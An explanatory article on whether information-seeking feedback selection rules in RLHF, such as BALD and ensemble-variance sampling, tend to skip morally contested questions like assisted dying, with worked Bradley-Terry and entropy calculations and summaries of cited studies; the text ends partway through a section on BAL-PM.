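# Do information-seeking feedback strategies avoid morally contested questions?

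## What is an information-seeking feedback strategy, and what is a morally contested question?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems, especially large language models, on people's judgements of the systems' output. The people who give these judgements, called raters, usually see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Raters' time is expensive, so some developers use an algorithm to pick the comparisons that should teach the model most. A rule for picking these comparisons is an information-seeking feedback strategy. Many of these rules give a low score to questions whose answers would stay unpredictable however many raters answered them. Morally contested questions, which divide people by their values, seem likely to score low. One example is whether a doctor may help a dying patient to end their life. A strategy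 that skipped such questions would leave the model with little human guidance on them.

### From raters' choices to a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example responses written by people. Next they collect raters' choices between pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores the quality of responses. Finally they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. Developers use comparisons because qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to pin down in one correct answer, and most people find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to write the ideal one.

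No rater ever reports a score. Training has to recover the scores from the choices, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The chance of preferring A is thus a logistic function of the reward gap, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Training starts from the observed choices and searches for the scores that make them most probable. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the gaps.

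A user might write that their terminally ill father wants a doctor to help him die, and ask whether that would be wrong. Reply A is that it is permissible if the father has decided freely. Reply B is that a doctor should never end a life, and it recommends palliative care. If two thirds of a large group of raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the replies' scores is about 0.7 in A's favour. If half choose A, the gap is zero. The formula has no term for the person choosing. As Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, so any differences in their answers are treated as chance variation around a common set of scores.

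### Choosing which questions to ask

Active learning is training in which the learner chooses which examples people should label next. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a loop. The model trains on the examples labelled so far, a score called the acquisition function ranks the unlabelled examples, and people label the top ones. This repeats until the budget runs out or the model is accurate enough. In RLHF, the unlabelled examples are pairs of responses, and a label is a rater's choice between the two.

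*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) presents a system for building preference datasets that aims to label only the most informative pairs, because human annotation is expensive, especially in expert domains. Choosing pairs carefully also matters because some provide much more information than others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in one answer depends on how much the two responses differ in their features and on the product $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the rater picks A. The product is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and less than 0.05 when $p$ is 95%. A rater will almost always prefer a sensible reply to gibberish, so paying for that comparison yields very little information.

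Acquisition functions differ in how they treat answers that would stay hard to predict even with more labels. Uncertainty sampling selects the questions whose answers the model finds hardest to predict, whatever the reason. Other acquisition functions, such as information gain (the expected reduction in uncertainty about the model's parameters from one answer), are meant to count only the uncertainty that an answer would remove. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the main idea of active learning in this second sense, as querying the data points that quickly reduce epistemic uncertainty.

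Gruber and colleagues explain that the classical version of the loop assumes each item has a single true label and that whoever supplies the label does so without error. This is roughly right for photographs of cats and dogs, but it is doubtful that a single true label exists for the two replies about the dying father.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, introduce the two kinds of uncertainty with two questions that have the same possible answers. The first is whether a coin will land heads or tails. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because even the best model of a fair coin can offer only probabilities. The second is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili is just as unsure, but a dictionary would resolve the uncertainty, so it is epistemic. A single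 forecast can have little epistemic uncertainty and a lot of aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a weather forecaster with decades of records can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%. Similarly, a reward model with ten thousand answers on the assisted-dying pair would estimate the vote share (the proportion of raters who would choose A) precisely but still be unable to predict the next vote.

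Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes of points that overlap when the learner has one measurement of each point. In the overlap, more data of the same kind does not help. A second measurement separates the classes and removes the aleatoric uncertainty, but it increases the epistemic uncertainty because the larger model needs more data to fit. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty, also notes that measuring extra features can reduce the supposedly irreducible part. But *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) cites radioactive decay as an example of randomness that no richer model makes predictable.

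In the assisted-dying case, the missing measurement is who the rater is. A model given only the two replies can do no better than predict the share of votes each will get. If it is also given each rater's earlier answers, it might predict most of the individual votes, and part of its remaining uncertainty would come from having too few answers from each rater.

Researchers disagree about what to call this kind of uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools. One calls uncertainty aleatoric if no model in the chosen class can remove it, even when the class is a poor one, such as straight lines fitted to a curve. The other does not call uncertainty aleatoric if a better model would remove it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) adds a separate category for uncertainty that no amount of data from the usual source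 can remove but data from elsewhere can. That category fits this case fairly well, because a thousand more anonymous votes on assisted dying do not reveal which way a particular rater leans, while that rater's earlier answer about abortion might.

The first school's usage is the relevant one for a selection rule, because the rule computes its score from the model in use. In that usage, aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in answers that remains under a given model no matter how much data of the same kind people collect.

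### Four reasons for an even split

If a hundred raters compare the two replies and fifty choose each, the fitted reward gap is zero. Four very different situations produce this result.

The raters may be indifferent. Perhaps they judge only the tone, find both replies equally kind, and pick one more or less at random. Or each rater may waver, choosing A on Monday and B on Thursday. Or half of them may have missed a false statement in reply B about the father's treatment options, which might have led every rater to reject it if they had all noticed. In the last case, fifty raters believe that people may decide about their own deaths and fifty believe that no doctor may take a life. All of them know the relevant facts and would give the same answer next month.

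A morally contested question is one on which informed raters give stable, conflicting answers because they hold different values. Barbara Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses a broader term, human label variation, for all plausible differences between raters' labels, as distinct from labelling errors. The sources of this variation include ambiguous items and unsure raters as well as real disagreement.

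Asking the same people again separates some of these cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had participants decide which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated certain scenarios twice per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one scenario, the first patient stood to gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second stood to gain twenty years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and expected working hours. Across the 52 participants in the analysis, choices split 52.9% to 47.1%, yet the average participant gave their more frequent answer 86.4% of the time. Choosing by coin toss would have produced an average of about 59% on that measure over twenty repeats.

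So indifference cannot explain that split. Accidental choices cannot explain it either, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. Wavering explains some of it. Individual participants' stability on the controversial scenarios ranged from 50% to 100%, and was lower when their own priorities made the two patients nearly equal. Participants also took longer when they departed from their usual choice in this scenario, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1, which suggests they were torn rather than indifferent. Still, most of the even split looks like firm disagreement.

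Repetition is a weaker test for mistakes, because people can make the same mistake consistently. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) give the example of two raters who both consider sarcasm offensive, one of whom regularly fails to spot it. Their labels differ on every trial even though they have the same standard. In another example, one rater finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive on both occasions and the other on neither, because their standards differ. To distinguish such cases, Chew and colleagues check whether raters still agree with their own earlier judgements when they review them. They use a dataset of sentence pairs whose raters had explained each label in writing. Two months later, the same raters judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

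A disagreement can also be firm and free of error yet have nothing to do with morality. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two preference datasets in which several raters had compared each pair of replies. Preferences diverged in about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then sorted a sample of these cases from each dataset by cause, allowing several causes per case. Reply length was a cause in 38% of one sample and 44% of the other, and error in 14% and 24%. None of their ten categories is for moral disagreement as such. The closest are safety, which was a cause in 16% of one sample and none of the other, and disagreements over whether and how a model should refuse. A method that neglects disagreement in general will therefore mostly neglect disagreements about length and format, and only a small part of what it misses will be moral.

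The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists euthanasia, capital punishment, abortion and meat-eating as stock examples. The entry explains that two people may disagree about the death penalty only because they hold different beliefs about its effects, and evidence might bring them together. Philosophers call a moral disagreement radical if it would persist even without bias, missing evidence or faulty reasoning on either side. How much existing disagreement is radical remains an open question. The definition of a morally contested question is less strict. It requires raters to know the relevant facts and keep to their answers, but not to be ideal reasoners.

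A question can also be morally contested when opinion isn't evenly split. Ipsos' *2 in 3 Britons support legalisation of assisted dying in principle* (2026) reports a poll from late August 2026 in which support depended on the exact circumstances. The remaining third is a large minority, and changing a detail in the user's question about the father could make it larger or smaller.

### The suspicion as a chain

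Information-seeking strategies may avoid disputed questions because the acquisition function discounts aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between raters counts as aleatoric. But either premise can be false, and the conclusion can fail even if both are true.

Some acquisition functions don't apply the discount. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a method that selects near-ties (pairs with a small reward gap) on the grounds that the most ambiguous pairs are the most informative. An evenly split moral question has a reward gap of zero, so such a method would tend to select it.

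Whether disagreement counts as aleatoric depends on the model and on how much data it has had. Before any rater has answered, the model has no basis for predicting an even split, so it still has to learn the vote share. Once the model takes the rater's identity as an input, it can learn to predict much of the disagreement too. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) observes that the guidelines given to raters affect how much their responses vary, so developers can change the amount of disagreement, although many researchers treat such variation as irreducible. A model can also register little uncertainty of either kind when raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predict a clear winner on divided pairs much as they do on agreed ones, so an acquisition function that relies on such a model could skip a disputed question as already settled.

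An acquisition function only ranks the candidates, so a contested question with a low score still reaches raters if the budget is large or the rest of the pool scores lower. Kaufmann and colleagues note that some strategies also weigh how representative an example is of the whole pool. Such a strategy could still select a question about assisted dying if many users ask about it.

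## What does the mathematics say about a question that splits raters?

Information gain is the difference between two entropies. The first measures how hard the next answer is to predict. The second measures how hard it would still be to predict for someone who knew the model's parameters exactly. A question that splits raters is high on both, so subtracting the second removes most of the first. The question can score far below one on which raters agree, far above it, or about the same, depending on what the model treats as unknown: the vote share, which side has the majority, what kind of person is answering, or the gap between two rewards.

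### How the score subtracts disagreement

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. If a rater chooses A with probability $p$, the entropy of the choice in bits is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An even chance has an entropy of 1 bit, a 60% chance 0.97 bits, a 95% chance 0.29 bits, and a certainty zero.

A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of its parameters, written $\theta$, and narrows that distribution as answers arrive. The entropy of the distribution, $H[\theta]$, therefore measures how much there is still to learn. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, look for the question $x$ whose answer $y$ should lower this entropy most:

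$$\text{gain}(x) = H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H[\theta \mid y, x]\big]$$

Computing this directly is usually impractical. It takes a separate update of the model for every candidate question and every possible answer, and the entropy of a large set of parameters is hard to calculate. Houlsby and colleagues get round this with a symmetry. The information that the answer carries about the parameters equals the information that the parameters carry about the answer, because both are equal to $H[\theta] + H[y] - H[\theta, y]$. So the gain can also take this form:

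$$\text{gain}(x) = H[y \mid x] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big]$$

Both terms are now entropies of a single answer, which are easy to compute. The first is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second, the aleatoric part, is the average uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew $\theta$. Their difference is the epistemic part.

Suppose only two settings of the parameters are still plausible, and they are equally likely. Under one, 90% of raters choose A, and under the other, 10% do. The overall prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. The prediction under each setting has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The original formula gives the same result. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about which setting is right, and one answer shifts the odds to nine to one, which leaves 0.47 bits. If both settings instead put the chance of A at 50%, the gain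 is zero, but uncertainty sampling would treat the two cases alike because the overall prediction is still 50%.

Houlsby and colleagues call their score Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). "Disagreement" here means disagreement between plausible settings of the parameters, not between raters. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) explain in *BatchBALD* that the score is high when the overall prediction is uncertain but each plausible setting gives a confident prediction.

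The subtraction is meant to steer selection away from noisy points. Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial dataset with a block of such points on the boundary between two classes. Selection by total entropy did badly on it, because that score doesn't account for what the model has learned about the noise. On many of their real datasets, total entropy did as well as BALD. They took this as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. Without any noise, the subtracted term is zero and the two scores are identical.

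A disputed moral question resembles that noisy block if the model has nothing to learn from it except that people disagree.

### A separate vote share for each question

The simplest model gives every question its own vote share $\theta$ and starts with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose twenty raters split 10–10 on the two replies about the dying father, and all twenty chose the correct reply in a second pair, where one reply gets a sum right and the other gets it wrong.

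With $a$ votes for one reply and $b$ for the other, the chance that the next rater picks the first is $(a+1)/(a+b+2)$. That is 50% for the disputed pair and 95.5% for the agreed pair, so the entropies are 1 bit and 0.27 bits. Uncertainty sampling uses only this entropy, so it scores the disputed pair almost four times as high.

Information gain then subtracts the average entropy that would remain if the vote shares were known. For the 10–10 split, this average is $1/12 + 1/13 + \dots + 1/22 = 0.671$ nats (the natural-logarithm unit of entropy), or 0.968 bits. For the unanimous pair, it is $(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/21)/22 = 0.166$ nats, or 0.239 bits. The gains are therefore 0.032 bits for the disputed pair and 0.028 bits for the unanimous one. The subtraction removes the strong preference for the disputed pair but doesn't create a preference against it.

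An approximation shows why the two scores are so close. When the model has a fairly good estimate $\bar\theta$ of the vote share after $n$ answers,

$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{2\,\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta)} = \frac{1}{2(n+3)}\ \text{nats}$$

An evenly split vote share is harder to estimate than a lopsided one, so there is more left to learn about it. But each vote is also noisier, so one more vote is less informative. The two effects cancel, so the vote share does not appear in the formula.

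The score then depends mainly on the number of answers. A question that nobody has answered scores 0.279 bits. The score falls to 0.058 bits after a 5–5 split and to 0.0036 after a 100–100 split, compared with 0.0030 after a 200–0 result. A selection rule based on this model would spread its requests for answers almost evenly across the pool, so contested questions would get roughly their proportional share.

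The score can still be badly wrong about a particular question. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that BALD only estimates how much uncertainty more data will remove, and that this estimate can be far off when data are scarce, because the model must simulate future answers from the few it has seen. If opinion on a question is evenly split, there is a one in four chance that the first three raters all agree. If they do, the model gives a fourth matching vote an 80% chance, with an entropy of 0.72 bits, and the score is in effect a forecast that unlimited further votes would lower this entropy by 0.12 bits. But those votes would reveal the even split and raise the entropy by 0.28 bits.

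This error does little harm to question selection. Three matching votes give a gain of 0.121 bits and a 2–1 split gives 0.129, so the question's rank barely changes. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise find, in simple simulations, that BALD tracks the short-run gain from the next answer, which is what a selection rule needs, better than it tracks the long-run fall in uncertainty.

### When the model expects a split in advance

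Aversion to contested questions appears when the model can predict fairly well from the start how divided raters will be. It could learn to do this from earlier votes if raters had tended to split on questions about euthanasia but not on questions about arithmetic.

In the extreme case, the model specifies the exact size of the majority but not which reply it favours, and both replies are equally likely to be the more popular one. The majority is 60% of raters on one question and 95% on another. Before any votes, the predicted chance that a rater will favour a given reply is 50% on both questions, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. Learning which reply is more popular would reduce the entropy to 0.971 bits on the first question and 0.286 bits on the second. One rater's answer therefore provides 0.029 bits of information about which reply is more popular on the 60/40 question and 0.714 bits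 on the 95/5 question, about 25 times as much. If raters split exactly evenly, there is no majority to find and the gain is zero.

One vote is enough to identify the majority with 95% confidence on the 95/5 question, but the 60/40 question takes about 65 votes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* derives the same formula, $1 - h(\varepsilon)$ in bits, for a hidden coin flip that decides which of two answers has probability $\varepsilon$. It also shows that after $k$ answers, the remaining uncertainty about the coin flip is at most $\big(2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\big)^k$ nats. Each answer shrinks this bound by 2% for a 60/40 question and by 56% for a 95/5 question.

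A large enough budget can end the avoidance. After one vote, the 95/5 question's score falls to 0.167 bits, and after two matching votes it falls to 0.010, below the 60/40 question's 0.029. So the rule would select the 60/40 question once raters had answered each of the 95/5 questions at least twice. But the pool of response pairs can be much larger than the budget for labels, in which case the labels would run out first.

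A milder version of this effect occurs even when the model is uncertain about the exact split. Suppose that, for moral questions, the model assigns about two thirds of its probability to vote shares between 39% and 61% (a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 10). The first answer to such a question is worth 0.035 bits. Suppose that, for factual questions, it assigns a 41% probability to a majority above 90% (a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to one half). The first answer to one of those is worth 0.443 bits, almost thirteen times as much, although the model gives each answer a 50% probability on both kinds of question.

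Of the models considered here, this one best fits the suspicion that information-seeking strategies avoid morally contested questions. The avoidance comes from the model's expectations about moral questions as a class. Without them, it would give every unanswered question the same score.

### When the rater's group is the unknown

In both of these models the raters are interchangeable. Now suppose they come from two groups of equal size. In one group 95% of people choose the reply that permits assisted dying, and in the other 5% do. The model has learned both figures but has no information about which group a new rater belongs to.

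The new rater is equally likely to give either answer, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. If we knew the rater's group, the entropy would be 0.286 bits. The answer therefore provides 0.714 bits of information, all about the rater. A question on which 95% of each group choose the same reply provides none, because the answer doesn't help to tell the groups apart. The rule would now select the disputed question and skip the agreed one.

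The arithmetic is the same as for the 95/5 question with an unknown majority, but the hidden fact is now about the rater rather than the question. If the model treated the raters as anonymous members of one population, it would already have the vote share, exactly 50%, and the information gain would be zero. Whether this question comes first or last in the queue therefore depends on whether the model has a variable for the rater.

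Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) give a general form of this point in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*. They split aleatoric uncertainty into specification uncertainty, which a hidden variable would explain, and a residue that would remain even if that variable were known. Their hidden variable is what a user meant by an incomplete prompt, such as "Who won the race?" If the hidden variable is instead the rater's group, the 1 bit of uncertainty about the disputed question divides into 0.714 bits of specification uncertainty and 0.286 bits of residue, with no epistemic uncertainty about the vote shares. Vashurin and colleagues note that the standard decomposition behind BALD merges specification uncertainty and the residue into one aleatoric term.

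In their experiments, separating the two helped to detect incomplete questions. They measured how often a score ranks an incomplete question above a complete one, where chance is 0.5. With a small Gemma language model and questions they had deliberately damaged, specification uncertainty scored 0.78, BALD's aleatoric term 0.74 and its epistemic term 0.60. On naturally ambiguous questions, the scores were 0.66, 0.50 and 0.54, in the same order. They didn't test disagreement between raters, where the model would have to learn the groups from people's answers.

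A developer can also stop the score from favoring the disputed question without changing the model. Houlsby and colleagues give a version of their score for models in which only some of the unknowns matter. It averages over the others, called nuisance parameters, before computing the second entropy. If the developer treats the rater's group as a nuisance parameter, the second entropy for the disputed question rises from 0.286 to 1 bit and the gain falls from 0.714 to zero.

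Even when the rule treats a rater's group as something to learn, contested questions quickly become less informative. There is only 1 bit to learn about each rater's group. After one answer, a second contested question of the same kind is worth 0.167 bits, and after two answers that point to the same group, a third is worth 0.010. The rule would therefore ask each new rater one or two contested questions and then move on to other questions.

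Developers often collect answers in batches, though, and simple batch selection misses this overlap. It takes the questions with the highest individual scores, so ten such disputed questions for a new rater would appear to offer 7.14 bits of information about a 1-bit fact. Kirsch and colleagues instead score the whole batch jointly, which counts shared information only once. They found that batches chosen by individual scores trained a worse model than random batches did on a set of handwritten digits that contained each image three times with slight variations.

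Information about a rater is also useful only if it improves some later prediction. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that the value of an answer for a given prediction is the information it carries about the hidden variable, minus the information it would still carry about that variable if the outcome being predicted were already known. If a rater answers one question and never returns, knowing their group doesn't help predict how other people will vote. The two terms are then equal, so the answer has no value for predicting those votes, even though BALD still scores it at 0.714 bits. Favoring contested questions makes practical sense when the same people answer repeatedly, or when the model will later serve the individuals it has learned about.

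### One reward for everybody

The Bradley-Terry model has no variable for the rater, and its unknown is the gap between two scores. Houlsby and colleagues extend BALD to this kind of problem, using a slightly different S-shaped curve in place of the logistic one.

Suppose the model's uncertainty about the gap has a standard deviation of $s$, and $p$ is the predicted chance of choosing A. The slope of the logistic curve at that point is $p(1-p)$. A spread of $s$ in the gap therefore becomes a spread of about $p(1-p)s$ in the predicted choice, and a variance of about $(p(1-p))^2s^2$. Dividing by $2p(1-p)$, as in the approximation for vote shares, gives

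$$\text{gain} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,s^2\ \text{nats}$$

Near-ties score highest on both variance in predicted choice and information gain. If $s$ is small and equal for both pairs, a pair with an expected gap of zero has about 31 times the variance and about 5.5 times the information gain of a pair with an expected gap of three, where $p$ is about 95%. With a large initial uncertainty of $s = 1$, the approximation is rough, but the exact information gain is still higher for the near-tie, at 0.135 bits against 0.041.

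A near-tie is more informative if the two responses also differ in their features, a criterion that *Reviving The Classics* (2025) takes from classical experimental design. The model learns little from a comparison of two nearly identical replies. The two replies about assisted dying differ greatly in content and split the vote evenly, so comparing them scores high on both criteria.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to compare rules for selecting which pairs to judge when ranking items such as school essays. Selecting the pair with the highest entropy, meaning the one whose outcome was least predictable, recovered the true ranking best when noise was low to moderate. At the highest noise levels, a rule that aimed to separate the items' estimated scores did better.

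The preference for a near-tie fades once the model has a precise estimate of the gap. About 400 votes on an evenly split pair reduce $s$ from 1 to 0.1, and the gain from another vote drops to 0.0018 bits. A near-tie also loses its lead if all pairs receive equally many votes, because each vote reduces uncertainty about the gap faster for a near-tie than for other pairs. Since a reward model uses the same features for many pairs, votes on similar questions might even give it an estimate of zero with little uncertainty before anyone has voted on this one.

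A gap of zero also misdescribes a moral conflict. Suppose half the raters have a gap of +3 between the replies and the other half have a gap of −3. Each half chooses its favourite 95% of the time, and the fitted gap is zero. If each rater casts a single anonymous vote, these divided raters generate the same data as indifferent ones, and no number of votes can distinguish the two groups. So the model can select a contested question many times and still record it as a tie.

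Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that a false tie can also arise when raters miss a subtle difference that they would agree on if they noticed it. Xing's model multiplies the reward gap that careful thought would reveal between two replies by an attention factor. With a gap of three and an attention factor of 0.1, only 57% of raters choose the better reply. Because the vote is almost even, a rule based on the Bradley-Terry model scores the pair highly, although each answer provides very little information about the real gap. The number of answers needed to find the better reply grows with the inverse square of attention, so a factor of 0.1 requires about a hundred times as many answers as full attention.

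Xing also shows that when no single reward fits all the votes, the fitted scores depend on which pairs raters compare. In one example with three replies, the majority favours the better reply in every pair, but the second-best reply beats the worst by a much larger margin than the best reply does. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the second-best reply first. The same equations rank the best reply first if raters compare it with the second-best more than twice as often as they compare either of the other pairs. A selection rule can therefore change what the model learns about people's preferences as well as how fast it learns. This can also happen when raters' values conflict, because the combined votes of different groups may not fit a single set of scores.

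### What changes with a different loss function

Epistemic uncertainty also depends on how predictions are scored. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that BALD equals the model's expected regret under log loss. Log loss penalises a forecast according to how little probability it gave to the actual answer, and regret is the extra loss compared with predicting the true probabilities. In their example, the true probability of "cat" is 90% and the model's estimate is 55%. The regret is 0.29 nats under log loss, but zero under zero-one loss, which counts only whether the predicted answer is right, because the model already predicts "cat".

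Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, turn these regrets into a family of uncertainty scores. For a question with two answers and an unknown vote share, the zero-one version is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\theta, 1-\theta)\big] - \max(\bar\theta, 1-\bar\theta)$$

With zero-one loss, the score is the expected improvement in accuracy from learning the true vote share. After the 10–10 split, the model can predict the next vote correctly only half the time. Someone who knew the vote share could always predict the majority's answer and would be right 58.4% of the time on average, so the score is 0.084. After the 20–0 result, the chance that the majority is on the other side is about one in two million, and the score is 0.00000002. The rule would therefore choose the disputed question every time, whereas with log loss the two questions scored almost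 the same. Squared loss falls between these two results, and the disputed question's score is about 5.8 times the agreed one's.

Zero-one loss favours questions with close votes, which are not quite the same as contested questions. After a 14–6 split, close to the two-thirds support for assisted dying in the British poll, the zero-one score is 0.0034, about a twenty-fifth of the score for 10–10. Information gain is 0.032 bits for both splits. Under zero-one loss, asking loses most of its value once the majority is fairly clear, however large and firm the minority is.

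Changing the loss also does not remove the aversion that comes from expecting a split. When the size of the majority is known but its side is not, the zero-one score is 0.10 for a 60/40 question and 0.45 for a 95/5 question. The 95/5 question still scores higher, but by a factor of 4.5 instead of 25.

Hofman and colleagues found that active learning with the zero-one score needed the fewest labels in tests on images of digits, clothes and medical samples. They attribute this to the score's focus on cases where plausible predictions differ about the most likely class. Each of those images has one accepted label, so the task is only to find the most likely class. On a moral question, finding the majority answer doesn't show how many people reject it.

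High regret on one question doesn't guarantee that asking it will improve the model on others. Paplhám and colleagues tested this on image datasets with several human labels per image, so they could calculate the regret and use it to choose which images to label. On a group of datasets that included plankton and tree species, choosing by regret did about as well as random selection or worse. Choosing by the plain entropy of the model's prediction generally worked better.

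The table compares a disputed and an agreed question under each set of assumptions. The scores are in bits, except in the last row, where they are gains in accuracy. They are for a model that computes both entropies exactly, which large neural networks often fail to do.

| What the model has to learn | Disputed question | Agreed question | Effect on selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question's vote share, after 20 votes | 10–10 split: 0.032 | 20–0 result: 0.028 | Almost neutral |
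| Which side has the majority, given its size | 60/40 split: 0.029 | 95/5 split: 0.714 | Strong avoidance |
| Which of two groups the rater belongs to | Groups split 95/5 and 5/95: 0.714 | Both groups split 95/5: 0 | Attraction, for the first question or two per rater |
| The gap between two shared rewards, with a standard deviation of 1 | Expected gap of 0: 0.135 | Expected gap of 3: 0.041 | Attraction that fades as votes arrive |
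| Each question's vote share, after 20 votes, with zero-one loss | 10–10 split: 0.084 | 20–0 result: 0.00000002 | Strong attraction to close votes |

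## Which feedback strategies in use discount disagreement?

Under most published strategies, a question that splits raters evenly scores low once the model has learned that the split is even. Information gain and related measures exclude the noise in raters' answers, while several newer rules select pairs in which one response scores much higher than the other, which an even split rules out. It is harder to say whether contested questions are left out in practice, because in most of the experiments a single reward function or a single AI judge supplied the answers.

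### Easy questions for robots

Robotics researchers have used the discount. A household robot that clears the table has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) studies robots that learn such preferences by showing a person two possible movements and asking which is better. The robot treats the person's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, and keeps a probability distribution over the weights.

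A popular rule at the time, volume removal, selects the question whose answer should eliminate the most candidate weights. For a choice between two options, its score comes to

$$1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the overall predicted chance that the person picks the first option. The score peaks at 50% whatever the reason for the uncertainty, so volume removal ranks two-way questions exactly as uncertainty sampling does.

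Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives its maximum score to a question that reveals nothing. If the robot shows $K$ copies of the same movement, the person can only pick at random, yet the score is $1 - 1/K$, the highest possible. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice because the search for the best question usually stopped at a different one first. Even then, the questions could be very hard to answer. If the right speed might be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the robot asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which look the same.

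Information gain avoids this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty. A question scores highest when half of the possible owners would almost certainly pick the first option and the other half the second. Bıyık and colleagues call such a question "easy" because every possible owner would know which option to pick.

They compared the two rules in four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, with 100 randomly drawn rewards. Information gain approached the true weights faster in all four. Simulated users made far fewer wrong choices with information-gain questions than with volume-removal questions, and slightly fewer than with random ones. In a user study, 15 people took part in two of the simulated tasks and 12 worked with a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each rule in mixed order, without knowing which rule produced each question. Participants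 rated the information-gain questions as easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

An easy question of this kind is contested if the weights describe different people. The choice between the two replies about the dying father is an example, because each rater has a firm answer but the population is evenly split. A system that learns one person's values at a time would therefore select such questions, as in the earlier case where the rater's group was unknown.

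Pooling everyone's votes into one set of weights stops the strategy from favoring contested questions, because the model then records the split as a tie. The user study by Bıyık and colleagues doesn't test pooling, since the robot learned a separate reward for each participant. They also asked participants to rank the features beforehand so that their answers would be consistent.

In their framework, the developer can also lower a question's rank by subtracting a penalty from its information gain, for example for the time it takes to answer. The developer stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. People can be slow to answer a moral dilemma even if they give the same answer every time. A time penalty could then exclude the dilemma even though the answer contains little noise.

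### What the rules for language models score

Language-model developers usually pool raters' choices, so the discount can steer their requests away from contested questions. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) uses a rule that applies the discount without any subtraction. For each prompt (a user's request), the language model writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model includes an ensemble of 100 variants, small networks that share one large network underneath. Each variant estimates the chance that a rater prefers one response to the other, and the system asks a rater to choose between the responses in the pair for which these estimates vary most.

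If half the variants put the chance at 90% and half at 10%, the variance is 0.16. If all of them put it at 50%, the variance is zero, even if real raters would split evenly. Before the ensemble has learned much, though, the rule tends to select pairs of responses with opposed content. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks whether a sentence about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral". The two replies about assisted dying would probably have high variance at that stage too.

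Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, use BALD itself, also with an ensemble, and add a term for variety. Their method, BAL-PM, selects the prompt $x$ and responses $y_1, y_2$ with the highest value of

$$\text{BALD}(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\, H(\text{prompts selected so far, plus } x)$$

The second term is high if the language model's internal representation of the new prompt is far from those of the prompts already selected. The constant $\beta$ sets how much weight variety gets. Raters' answers affect only the first term.

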